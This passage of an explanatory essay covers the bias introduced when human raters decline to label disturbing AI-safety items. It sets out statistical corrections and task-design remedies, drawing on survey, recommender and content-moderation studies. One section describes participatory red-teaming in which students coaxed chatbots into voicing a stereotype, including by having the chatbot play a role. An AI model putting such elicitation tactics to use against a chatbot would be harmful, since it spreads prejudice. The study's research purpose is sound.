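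PAIR has nothing to copy when no troubled rater has labelled an item. If items like the self-harm one each get three labels from raters who accept them, about 48 per cent would have this problem. A developer could still copy troubled raters' labels on other items, but would then rely on the model to apply those raters' views to the items they didn't label. Copying also makes the data look more certain than it is, because a duplicate label adds no information.

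### What quotas repaired in a survey about sex

The best real test of such adjustments on a sensitive subject is *Nonprobability Web Surveys to Measure Sexual Behaviors and Attitudes* (Erens, Burkill and colleagues, 2014). It compared four online surveys with Natsal-3, a national survey of sexual behaviour in Britain. Natsal-3 sent interviewers to randomly chosen households, and 57.7 per cent of the people selected took part. The online surveys asked the same questions of volunteers from three companies' panels, with about 2,000 people in each survey. All the comparisons covered people aged 18 to 44.

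The companies used quotas to balance the samples during recruitment, as weights do afterwards. Two surveys had basic quotas for age, sex, partnership and region. The other two had modified quotas for traits that the researchers chose because they were related to people's answers about sex. These traits included the age at which people left education, how often they drank and what they thought of same-sex relationships.

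Erens and colleagues compared each online survey with Natsal-3 on 35 estimates. They expressed each difference as an odds ratio, always written as at least 1, so an average of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Online survey | Average odds ratio, men | Average odds ratio, women | Estimates significantly different, men | Estimates significantly different, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quotas, company A | 1.98 | 1.51 | 26 of 35 | 26 of 35 |
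| Basic quotas, company B | 1.62 | 1.32 | 25 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Modified quotas, company B | 1.57 | 1.40 | 26 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Modified quotas, company C | 1.70 | 1.44 | 25 of 35 | 25 of 35 |

Company B's modified quotas brought men's results significantly closer to Natsal-3 than the two basic surveys combined. Both modified surveys also improved women's answers to opinion questions that Natsal-3 interviewers had asked aloud. Women's results didn't improve overall, and company C's quotas moved some of their reported behaviour further from Natsal-3.

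The improvement for men looks even smaller within a single company. Company B's average for men went from 1.62 with basic quotas to 1.57 with modified ones, while its average for women got worse. Much of the apparent gain comes from company A's poor result, which suggests that the choice of panel mattered at least as much as the quotas.

Some errors were very large. In Natsal-3, 3 per cent of men reported a male partner in the past five years, compared with 7.9 to 12.9 per cent in the online surveys. People may be more candid online, and Natsal-3 had its own non-respondents, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But the online surveys were also less accurate than Natsal-3 on facts such as housing and ethnicity, for which Erens and colleagues had official figures. Even with very large panels, the survey companies couldn't fill every quota. They couldn't find enough people who had left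 school early, for instance, and had to relax the targets.

A rating platform resembles these panels because its members volunteer to join and then choose which sensitive tasks to do. A developer who matches them to the census on age and sex will still know little about whether they are representative in other ways.

### Selection models

Selection models, which economists associate with James Heckman, are meant for judgments that are missing not at random. In a simple version, each rater has two hidden scores:

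willingness score = effect of known traits + u

severity score = effect of known traits + v

The rater labels the item if the willingness score is high enough and calls it harmful if the severity score is high enough. The terms u and v cover everything the developer hasn't recorded. If u and v are unrelated, weighting on known traits is enough. If they are negatively correlated, the missing raters tend to be the severe ones, and the model raises the estimate to make up for their absence.

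To estimate that correlation reliably, the developer needs an instrument, which is something that changes willingness but has no direct effect on judgment. A randomly assigned bonus is a good candidate. In the bonus example, the developer has four counts, which are the numbers of "harmful" and "not harmful" labels at each rate of pay. The four unknowns are the share of all raters who would say "harmful", willingness at ordinary pay, the effect of the bonus on willingness, and the effect of a rater's own judgment on willingness. Four counts are just enough to solve for four unknowns, and the share who would say "harmful" comes out at 52 per cent.

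Following this logic, Bailey looks for weights that make the average answer the same in both randomly assigned groups, as it should be when people who didn't answer are included. He then combines the weights with a second model that fills in the missing answers. The combined estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it is sound in large samples if at least one of the two models is right, though both models still depend on the instrument.

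In Bailey's survey, 77 per cent of those who answered said they were absolutely certain to vote. Ordinary weighting reduced that to 75 per cent, and his method reduced it to about 57 per cent, which is closer to typical turnout in American midterm elections. His method had wider margins of error than ordinary weighting, even with 1,501 respondents and an instrument with a very strong effect. Selection also varied between groups. Bailey found almost no bias overall in approval of Donald Trump, but among white people in the Midwest he estimated approval at 58 per cent, compared with 43 per cent from ordinary weighting. A developer who found no skew in a whole rater pool could likewise miss a large one among, say, religious raters.

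These figures depend on Bailey's stated assumption that the instrument does not affect people differently according to the answer they would give. His own instrument might violate it, because offering people sport instead of politics should appeal most to those who don't care about politics, who are also less likely to vote. Offering raters other work has the same weakness in safety labelling, since those most upset by self-harm have the most reason to accept. A bonus seems safer, but it may work best on people who need the money, and they may judge the item differently.

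Some models use a measure of reluctance among the people who did respond instead of an instrument. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, measured reluctance by how much respondents had liked being interviewed for a large American election survey. Their method assumes that non-respondents continue the trend from people who enjoyed the interview to people who disliked it. Assuming that 65 per cent of people hadn't responded, they estimated a correlation of 0.47 between reluctance and dissatisfaction with life. The correction raised the estimated share of people not at all satisfied with their lives from 2 to 15 per cent. For views on the death penalty, the correlation was 0.03 and the correction barely changed the results.

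The large correction needs some caution. A gloomy person may rate both their life and the interview low without being any less willing to take part, and Lafférs and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a definitive figure. For raters, the skip log measures reluctance more directly. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses another measure, comparing early respondents with late ones to estimate the answers of people who never respond. In each case, the estimate for people who refuse everything depends on the shape of curve the researcher chose, and there are no data from those people to check it against.

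### Methods from film and song ratings

Recommender systems, which suggest films or songs, have a similar problem on a much larger scale, because people mostly rate things they expected to like. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied inverse-probability weighting to this problem. They estimated the probability that each person would rate each item, called a propensity, which is the same thing as willingness. During training, they divided the recommender's error on each recorded rating by that probability.

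The hard part is estimating willingness when it depends on the rating itself. Schnabel and colleagues do this with a small random sample of ratings and Bayes' rule:

willingness of people who hold a view = share of labels with that view × overall willingness / true share who hold it

If a random sample showed that 52 per cent of all raters would say "harmful", then 65 per cent of those raters (0.466 × 0.73 / 0.52) would be willing to rate the content, compared with 81 per cent of the others. A developer could estimate the two percentages on a few hundred items and use them to weight the labels on thousands of similar ones.

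Schnabel and colleagues had over 300,000 song ratings that Yahoo users had chosen to give, plus a set in which 5,400 users had each rated ten randomly chosen songs. They used 5 per cent of the random set to estimate willingness to rate, which reduced the average squared error on the rest from 1.891 to 0.989. In a second test, 290 MTurk workers rated coats in a mock online shop. The researchers estimated willingness only from traits such as age and interest in fashion, and the error fell much less, from 1.202 to 1.093. The two tests differ in many ways, but the results fit the pattern in the survey research, in which adjusting for known traits removes only part of the bias.

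Safety labelling lacks a random sample of ratings. Almost anyone will listen to ten random songs, but raters who decline disturbing conversations in the original task will also decline them in a random sample. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes unbiased ratings as costly and scarce even for ordinary products. Schnabel and colleagues' method also requires every rating to have some chance of appearing, so it doesn't work for raters who would never open an item about child abuse.

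*PUID* (Li, 2026) addresses hidden traits that affect both what people rate and how they rate it. These traits bias propensity weights even if the propensity model fits the recorded traits perfectly. Some methods assume that a person's true willingness to rate an item lies within a set distance of the estimate, and train a model to do well in the worst case within that range. For example, if the true odds could be up to twice or half the estimated odds, a rater with an estimated willingness of 73 per cent might be anywhere from 57 to 84 per cent willing. Li sets a separate range for each person and item, and makes it narrower where recorded traits predict participation well. The method outperformed competing methods on three datasets, but it assumes that good prediction leaves little room for hidden causes, which no one can check from the ratings alone.

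Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to preference models in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They took datasets with known labels, including the severity ratings in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, and simulated users who reacted to only some replies, with a probability that depended on their true opinion. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each model explained. On the safety data, the figure was 55 per cent with no correction, 59 per cent with simple propensity weighting, 50 per cent with a basic doubly robust method, and 79 per cent with the researchers' own method. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, both simple corrections did worse than no correction.

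The choice of correction also affected the assistants trained with these preference models. One small model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with the uncorrected preference model, and 0.93 when trained with the researchers' method. But the simulated users gave only positive signals, such as copying a reply, and the uncorrected preference model treated every silence as dislike. Part of the improvement came from fixing that mistake, which a developer with ordinary safety labels wouldn't make. The simulation also didn't include anyone who declined out of distress. The results show that selection can damage a preference model and that a poorly chosen correction can damage it further.

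### How different decliners would have to be

Since every correction relies on something the developer can't check, it helps to ask how wrong the labels would have to be before the verdict changed. Let L be the share of labels that say "harmful" and d the share of raters who declined. The verdict changes from "not harmful" to "harmful" if the share of decliners who would have said "harmful" is greater than

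(0.5 − (1 − d) × L) / d

For the self-harm item, the tipping point is (0.5 − 0.34)/0.27, or 59 per cent. The table gives the tipping points for other items. "Impossible" means the verdict would stand even if every decliner had said "harmful".

| Labels saying "harmful" | 10% decline | 27% decline | 50% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% | 81% | 59% | 53% |
| 40% | Impossible | 77% | 60% |
| 30% | Impossible | Impossible | 70% |
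| 20% | Impossible | Impossible | 80% |

A developer can use the log to calculate this for every item and concentrate on the fragile ones. Small panels add further uncertainty through the ordinary margin of error. If the 73 raters are a sample from a much larger population, that margin is about 11 points either way.

Whether a tipping point is plausible depends on what is known about differences between raters. The self-harm verdict changes if decliners are about 13 points more likely to say "harmful" than the raters who stayed. For any single trait that splits raters into two groups,

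gap between decliners and the rest = difference in group mix × difference in judgment

The largest demographic difference that Rastogi and colleagues found in ratings of images corresponds to about 14 points. A difference of that size could overturn the verdict by itself only if nearly all the decliners belonged to one group and nearly all the raters who stayed belonged to the other. The evidence on who declines doesn't suggest such a sharp split by age, gender or race.

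In the example, 89 per cent of decliners are troubled by the item, compared with 22 per cent of the raters who stayed, and troubled raters are 30 points more likely to say "harmful". Multiplying the 67-point and 30-point differences gives a 20-point gap between decliners and the raters who stayed, which is more than enough to change the verdict. Real decliners would probably also be troubled more often, since distress is a reason for declining. The difference in judgment is less certain, because no published study has measured it for safety raters. With the mix in the example, a difference of about 19 points would be enough to change the verdict.

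## Changing the work so that fewer raters have to decline

Statistical methods can only estimate what the missing raters would have said. Task designers can try to keep those raters by making the work less upsetting or easier to leave. But such changes may also alter who takes part or how they judge the content, which would replace one bias with another.

In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three people employed by rating platforms how workers should learn about a task's risks. In one-hour sessions, each person proposed features and criticised the researchers' mock-ups. The researchers didn't build or test any of the features, and the workers they spoke to had all stayed in the job. The study is therefore more useful as a source of ideas and objections than as evidence of what works.

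### Filters, odds and leaving with pay

An opt-in filter with a single switch loses people who object to only one kind of material. One task designer, T14, noted that workers may filter out a "sensitive" task that is milder than they imagine. Filters by category would let someone accept hate speech and decline self-harm. Suppose 30 of 100 raters switch off all harmful content, but only 10 of them mind reading about self-harm. Separate filters would bring the other 20 back for a self-harm item. The bias might not fall, though, if those 20 judge the item much as the existing raters do. The label would stay the same, and the 10 people whose views could have changed it would still be missing.

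Workers disagreed about such filters. W5 wanted them, and W10 didn't mind losing some work for the sake of their mental health. Three others preferred to read each warning and decide, because a filter might hide tasks they would have taken. P3, who worked for a platform, said the platform was exploring filters by topic but would need a large, accurately labelled set of tasks to make them work. Filters also work only if workers know their own limits. W6 had to see a violent fight in a task before realising that they never wanted to see anyone getting injured, so workers would need to be able to change their settings easily.

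P2, another platform employee, proposed telling workers the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harm. This is more informative than a general warning, but the odds have to be for the whole task. If each item has a 1 in 100 chance of being about self-harm, a worker who labels 200 items has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one such item.

P2 also suggested letting workers choose between one harmful item and five harmless ones for the same pay. Nobody would lose income by declining, and every choice would leave a record. But if each item takes two minutes and ordinary work pays $15 an hour, the five harmless items earn $2.50 in ten minutes, while the harmful one earns the same in two. Someone short of time or money would find that rate of $75 an hour hard to turn down. Qian and colleagues also doubt that platforms have enough harmless tasks to offer.

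Workers wanted to be able to stop, too. W2 found part of a task very stressful but felt they had to finish it. Several workers said people who leave because of the content should get paid for what they have done. T15, a task designer, agreed and would still use the unfinished work. A rater who can leave with pay has less reason to click through the remaining items without reading them, so more of the labels should reflect real judgments. But more people would probably leave. If the designer shuffles the items so that the worst don't all come at the end, those who leave early will at least have judged some of them.

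### Higher pay

W11 earned $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and four other workers thought $30 to $50 would be appropriate. T14 suggested that platforms charge 2 to 5 per cent more for such tasks. At W11's rate, that is between 25 and 63 cents an hour, if the worker gets all of it. P3 also supported higher pay, because repeatedly reviewing disturbing content is a burden that ordinary labelling doesn't impose.

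Some task designers worried that extra pay would do harm. T9 thought it would lead people who are sensitive to disturbing content to accept it "without even looking back". W3, a worker, said that many people already ignored warnings because they just wanted to get paid. T12 proposed paying more without advertising it, which would remove the temptation but also hide information workers need to decide whether a task is worth doing. Task designers have an interest in keeping pay low, but T9 could still be right, because the people who need the money most are the most likely to accept against their better judgment.

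One way to avoid this is to pay everyone on the project a higher hourly rate, including for time spent skipping, instead of paying extra for each disturbing item. A rater then earns no more by reading the self-harm item than by skipping it. Anthropic's early reviewers worked on roughly these terms, since they were paid by the hour and could skip conversations. The higher rate would still influence who joins the project, but not what they agree to read.

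### Blurring and greyscale

Some companies change the material itself. In 2019, Facebook gave its moderators controls to blur images and video and mute sound, according to *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020). Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether altered images are easier to bear.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), studied moderators at Google during their normal work. The moderators saw unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which the moderators found irritating. Negative feelings didn't change in either group. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so some may have felt better about greyscale because they expected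 it to help.

Das and colleagues compared six designs, each with about 100 MTurk workers. One group saw normal images and two saw images with a fixed blur. The other three could remove the blur, one with a slider, one by clicking on parts of the image and one by hovering over them. People with the slider reported more positive feelings afterwards than people who saw normal images. People with a fixed blur did not, so control over the blur may matter more than the blur itself.

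A more recent experiment found no benefit from greyscale or blurring. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to view 32 images, most of them disturbing, in normal, greyscale or blurred form. Anxiety and mood worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and the groups had similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images during the next few minutes. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why the blur didn't help.

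In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70 per cent picked normal images, about half of them because they wanted to judge the images accurately. People who chose blur or greyscale fared no better than those who chose normal images, and they found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen those formats. If raters make similar choices, an optional blur will do little to keep sensitive people in the pool. But participants picked one format for the whole task, so the experiment didn't test the image-by-image control that seemed to help in the study by Das and colleagues.

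More selective editing might work better. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring only part of an image reduced negative feelings by about 26 per cent, and 103 of 107 viewers could still tell what it showed. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025), greyscale made images less arousing, but pleasantness ratings ended up further from neutral than in any other condition. An AI editing method in the same study brought emotions closer to neutral by changing what the image showed. That makes it a poor choice for labelling, because the rater would be judging a different image.

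### Whether an altered item gets the same label

A fixed blur reduced accuracy in the experiment by Das and colleagues, in which workers sorted images into categories such as sexual, graphic or safe. Accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with a medium blur than with normal images, and 27 points lower with a strong blur. When workers could click or hover to see the original, their accuracy was within two points of normal and they were no slower.

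Lewitzka and Takarangi found that altering images made almost no difference to how well people spotted violations. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people identified an average of 13.6 in normal form and 13.4 or 13.5 in altered form. But the researchers had picked images that people judged similarly in every format. They also excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14 or wrongly marked a harmless image as a violation, which removed the people a blur was most likely to have misled. The result therefore doesn't show how altering borderline images would affect people's judgments.

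Text is harder to alter, because the words that upset people are often the ones they have to judge. *HateBuffer* tested two ways of softening comments on a fictional news site. One hid the group that a comment was about, and the other used a language model to reword insults. Eighty people in South Korea, in four groups of 20, rated how hateful 100 comments were and decided which to delete. Half of the comments were labeled as hate speech in an existing dataset.

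| What people saw | Average severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Decisions matching the dataset | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target group hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Insults reworded | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals available on a click | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

Mood and fatigue worsened about equally in every group, although 75 per cent of the people who saw reworded insults thought the rewording had protected them. The differences in severity and the extra time that rewording took were statistically significant, but the differences in decisions to keep or delete weren't. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on mood or accuracy.

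Softening comments lowered their severity by up to 0.38 points. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, a conversation beforehand raised harm ratings by slightly less, 0.34 points. A developer who only needs to know whether a comment breaks a written policy might accept a shift of that size. But if the developer wants to know how harmful people find the comment, softening it could introduce a larger error than losing the raters who declined.

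For the self-harm item, the designer could summarise the user's message and leave both replies intact, because the label applies only to the replies. The summary would still have to indicate roughly how serious the injury is, since first-aid advice that is sensible for a scratch could be dangerous for a deep cut.

### The tools workers use

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers about which protective tools were useful. Workers rated controls for video and audio speed highest, at an average of 4.1 out of 5, followed by automatic warnings and automatic content checks, both at 3.9. The longer people worked without a break, the more useful they rated blurring and blocked-out faces. These ratings are opinions, and participants in *HateBuffer* also believed in a tool that had no measurable effect on their mood.

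Many workers either lacked these tools or didn't use them. Of the 67 workers, 21 had no way to turn off video, and 24 could turn it off but never did. One interviewee needed a black-and-white filter, while another looked at unfiltered images to understand the context. Applying one setting to everyone would probably make the work harder for some workers.

Some red teamers start from a prepared list of prompts. One of them, P20, found it reassuring not to have come up with the prompts. A list may therefore keep some people from leaving the job, but they will find fewer new problems if they never go beyond it.

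### Breaks, limits and rotation

Poor sleep was linked to the number of hours people worked without a break (correlation 0.43) and to their total weekly exposure to disturbing content (0.36). Nearly half of those surveyed spent more than four hours a day on such content without a break. Both links are reasons to limit exposure, though a survey can't show that a limit would improve sleep. A limit won't work if managers still judge people by how much they get through, as many workers said theirs did.

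What people do during breaks may matter less. According to *HateBuffer*, pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents, but *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) found no benefit from cute or relaxing pictures for people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

Limits could also make labels more representative. Suppose a developer offers each of the 100 raters in the earlier example 50 items like the self-harm one. The 60 who are less troubled accept 95 per cent of them, or about 47 each, and the 40 who are troubled accept 40 per cent, or 20 each. The troubled raters then provide only 22 per cent of the labels, and 46.6 per cent of all labels are "harmful".

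Now suppose no rater may label more than 20 of the 50 items. The troubled raters label as many as before, and the others label less than half as many. If the developer spreads the work evenly over the items, troubled raters provide 40 per cent of the labels, matching their share of the pool, and the "harmful" share returns to 52 per cent. The developer gets 2,000 labels instead of 3,650, so it has to hire more people or accept fewer labels per item.

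This only works if troubled raters accept some items, and if their judgments of those items are representative of how they would judge the rest. Rotating people between disturbing and ordinary work has a similar effect, because no one stays on the disturbing work long enough to produce most of the labels. Rotation might also stop people from becoming hardened to the material, but it exposes more people to it.

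### Specialist teams and reserved places

P1, a platform employee, would restrict self-harm tasks to experts. Someone who works in counter-terrorism, for example, would be better prepared for disturbing content than an ordinary crowdworker. Other participants mentioned a pool of experienced workers who had done similar tasks well. Specialist teams keep disturbing content away from other workers and are easier to train and support, but some task designers objected because their tasks needed a diverse sample.

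Google's safety experts were far stricter than ordinary raters about the 350 chatbot conversations, so replacing ordinary raters with experts like these would change far more labels than declining does in the self-harm example. That may be an improvement if the experts wrote the policy and the aim is to apply it. But if the aim is to find out what the public thinks, the developer has replaced a slightly skewed sample with people who were never meant to represent the public.

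A developer can instead reserve places for groups that would otherwise be under-represented. This has the same weakness as weighting, because only members who are willing to do the work will fill those places. But it adds new judgments, whereas weighting only counts existing ones more heavily, and it guarantees that more than one or two people represent each of these groups.

### Giving some items to AI

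AI graders can review disturbing material so that people don't have to, but the effect on labels depends on which items the graders take. Some of the most horrible material is the easiest to judge. When Lewitzka and Takarangi had people test images, more than 93 per cent agreed that 14 of the images broke rules against content such as torture and dead bodies. If an AI grader takes items like these, it spares people a lot of distress with little harm to the labels, because raters who decline rarely change a verdict on which nearly everyone agrees.

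People then get the items that divide opinion. Some platforms already work this way, and *HateBuffer* gives the example of YouTube, which holds ambiguous comments for a person to review. People read less in total, but declining can do just as much damage as before, because the self-harm item would still go to them.

If the AI grader takes the most distressing items whether or not they are clear, its leanings replace those of the raters. Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more lenient than people about advice, and a newer grader with the same leaning might well pass the first-aid reply.

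Agreement with human labels can also make a grader look better than it is. *HateBuffer* cites a study of a well-known toxicity detection test in which a model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers accounted for the human raters' inconsistency. On that scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

AI graders sometimes fail to label an item, as happened with eight self-harm prompts in the test by Lyu and Rahmani. If a developer drops such items, the dataset has a gap much like the one left when raters decline. If the developer sends them to human raters instead, disturbing content makes up more of the raters' work. Suppose 40 of 1,000 items concern self-harm, and the grader fails on 20 of those and on nothing else. The human raters would then see only self-harm items, while a warning based on the original 1,000 would tell them to expect 4 per cent. That warning would be wrong, and more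 raters might decline. A developer can reduce the problem by trying a second model on the failed items first and rewriting the warning to describe those that remain.

### Asking the people whom the content hurts

Members of a group may notice harm to it that others miss. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, cite earlier research in which people from the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. They argue that the people most affected by a bias should have priority in judging it. But this means asking people to read insults about themselves at work.

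Kim and colleagues measured the burden this creates. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that many employers and others look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice, often by drawing on their own experience. One tutor had the chatbot play a parent who disparages a tutor after an interview. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

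Distress rose by about one standard deviation. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, whose reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how much of the distress came from being the target.

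The participants also reported a greater sense of agency from helping to protect others, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one ended the task ten minutes early. The researchers had warned applicants about the content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma. This precaution was sensible, but it excluded the views of some of the people whom the prejudice may have hurt most.

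P20, the red teamer who liked prepared prompts, told Zhang and colleagues that a team shouldn't consist only of white men, but that repeatedly seeing offensive material about yourself can have a long-term effect. A team that relies on its one Black member to judge racist output gets better labels, but that person has to do the most distressing work.

One answer is that adults can decide this for themselves, and that excluding people for their own good lets others decide what insults them. The 14 who wanted more time support that view. The argument is weaker when people need the money or can't predict how the work will affect them. Pendse and colleagues hold the employer responsible for protecting raters from this harm, as from other dangers at work. On that view, a rater's consent doesn't excuse a company from making the job safer first.

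Giving people the right to decline isn't enough protection either. In the study by Kimble and colleagues, students with probable post-traumatic stress disorder read the upsetting passage as readily as other students, although it distressed them more. Their symptoms hadn't worsened two weeks later, but they had read only one passage, whereas a rater may read hundreds. Some of the raters whom the work hurts most may therefore be among those who agree to do it. Limiting their exposure and offering support afterwards would help them, but better warnings might not.

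Developers can also ask less of the people affected. Someone who has self-harmed could help write the policy on first-aid advice, or judge a few summarised cases, without reading hundreds of messages. But written rules leave gaps, and people who know the subject may disagree with the designer about how to fill them. Qian and colleagues suggest replacing some small, isolated tasks with longer, collaborative work that gives people more context and more chances to opt out.

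Developers have no reason to press raters who declined an item if their answers could not change the verdict. Protecting raters then conflicts with representing their views only on items like the self-harm one, where the missing answers could change the result. If no suitable rater wants to read such an item on fair terms, the developer can record it as undecided instead of treating the verdict of the raters who did answer as everyone's.
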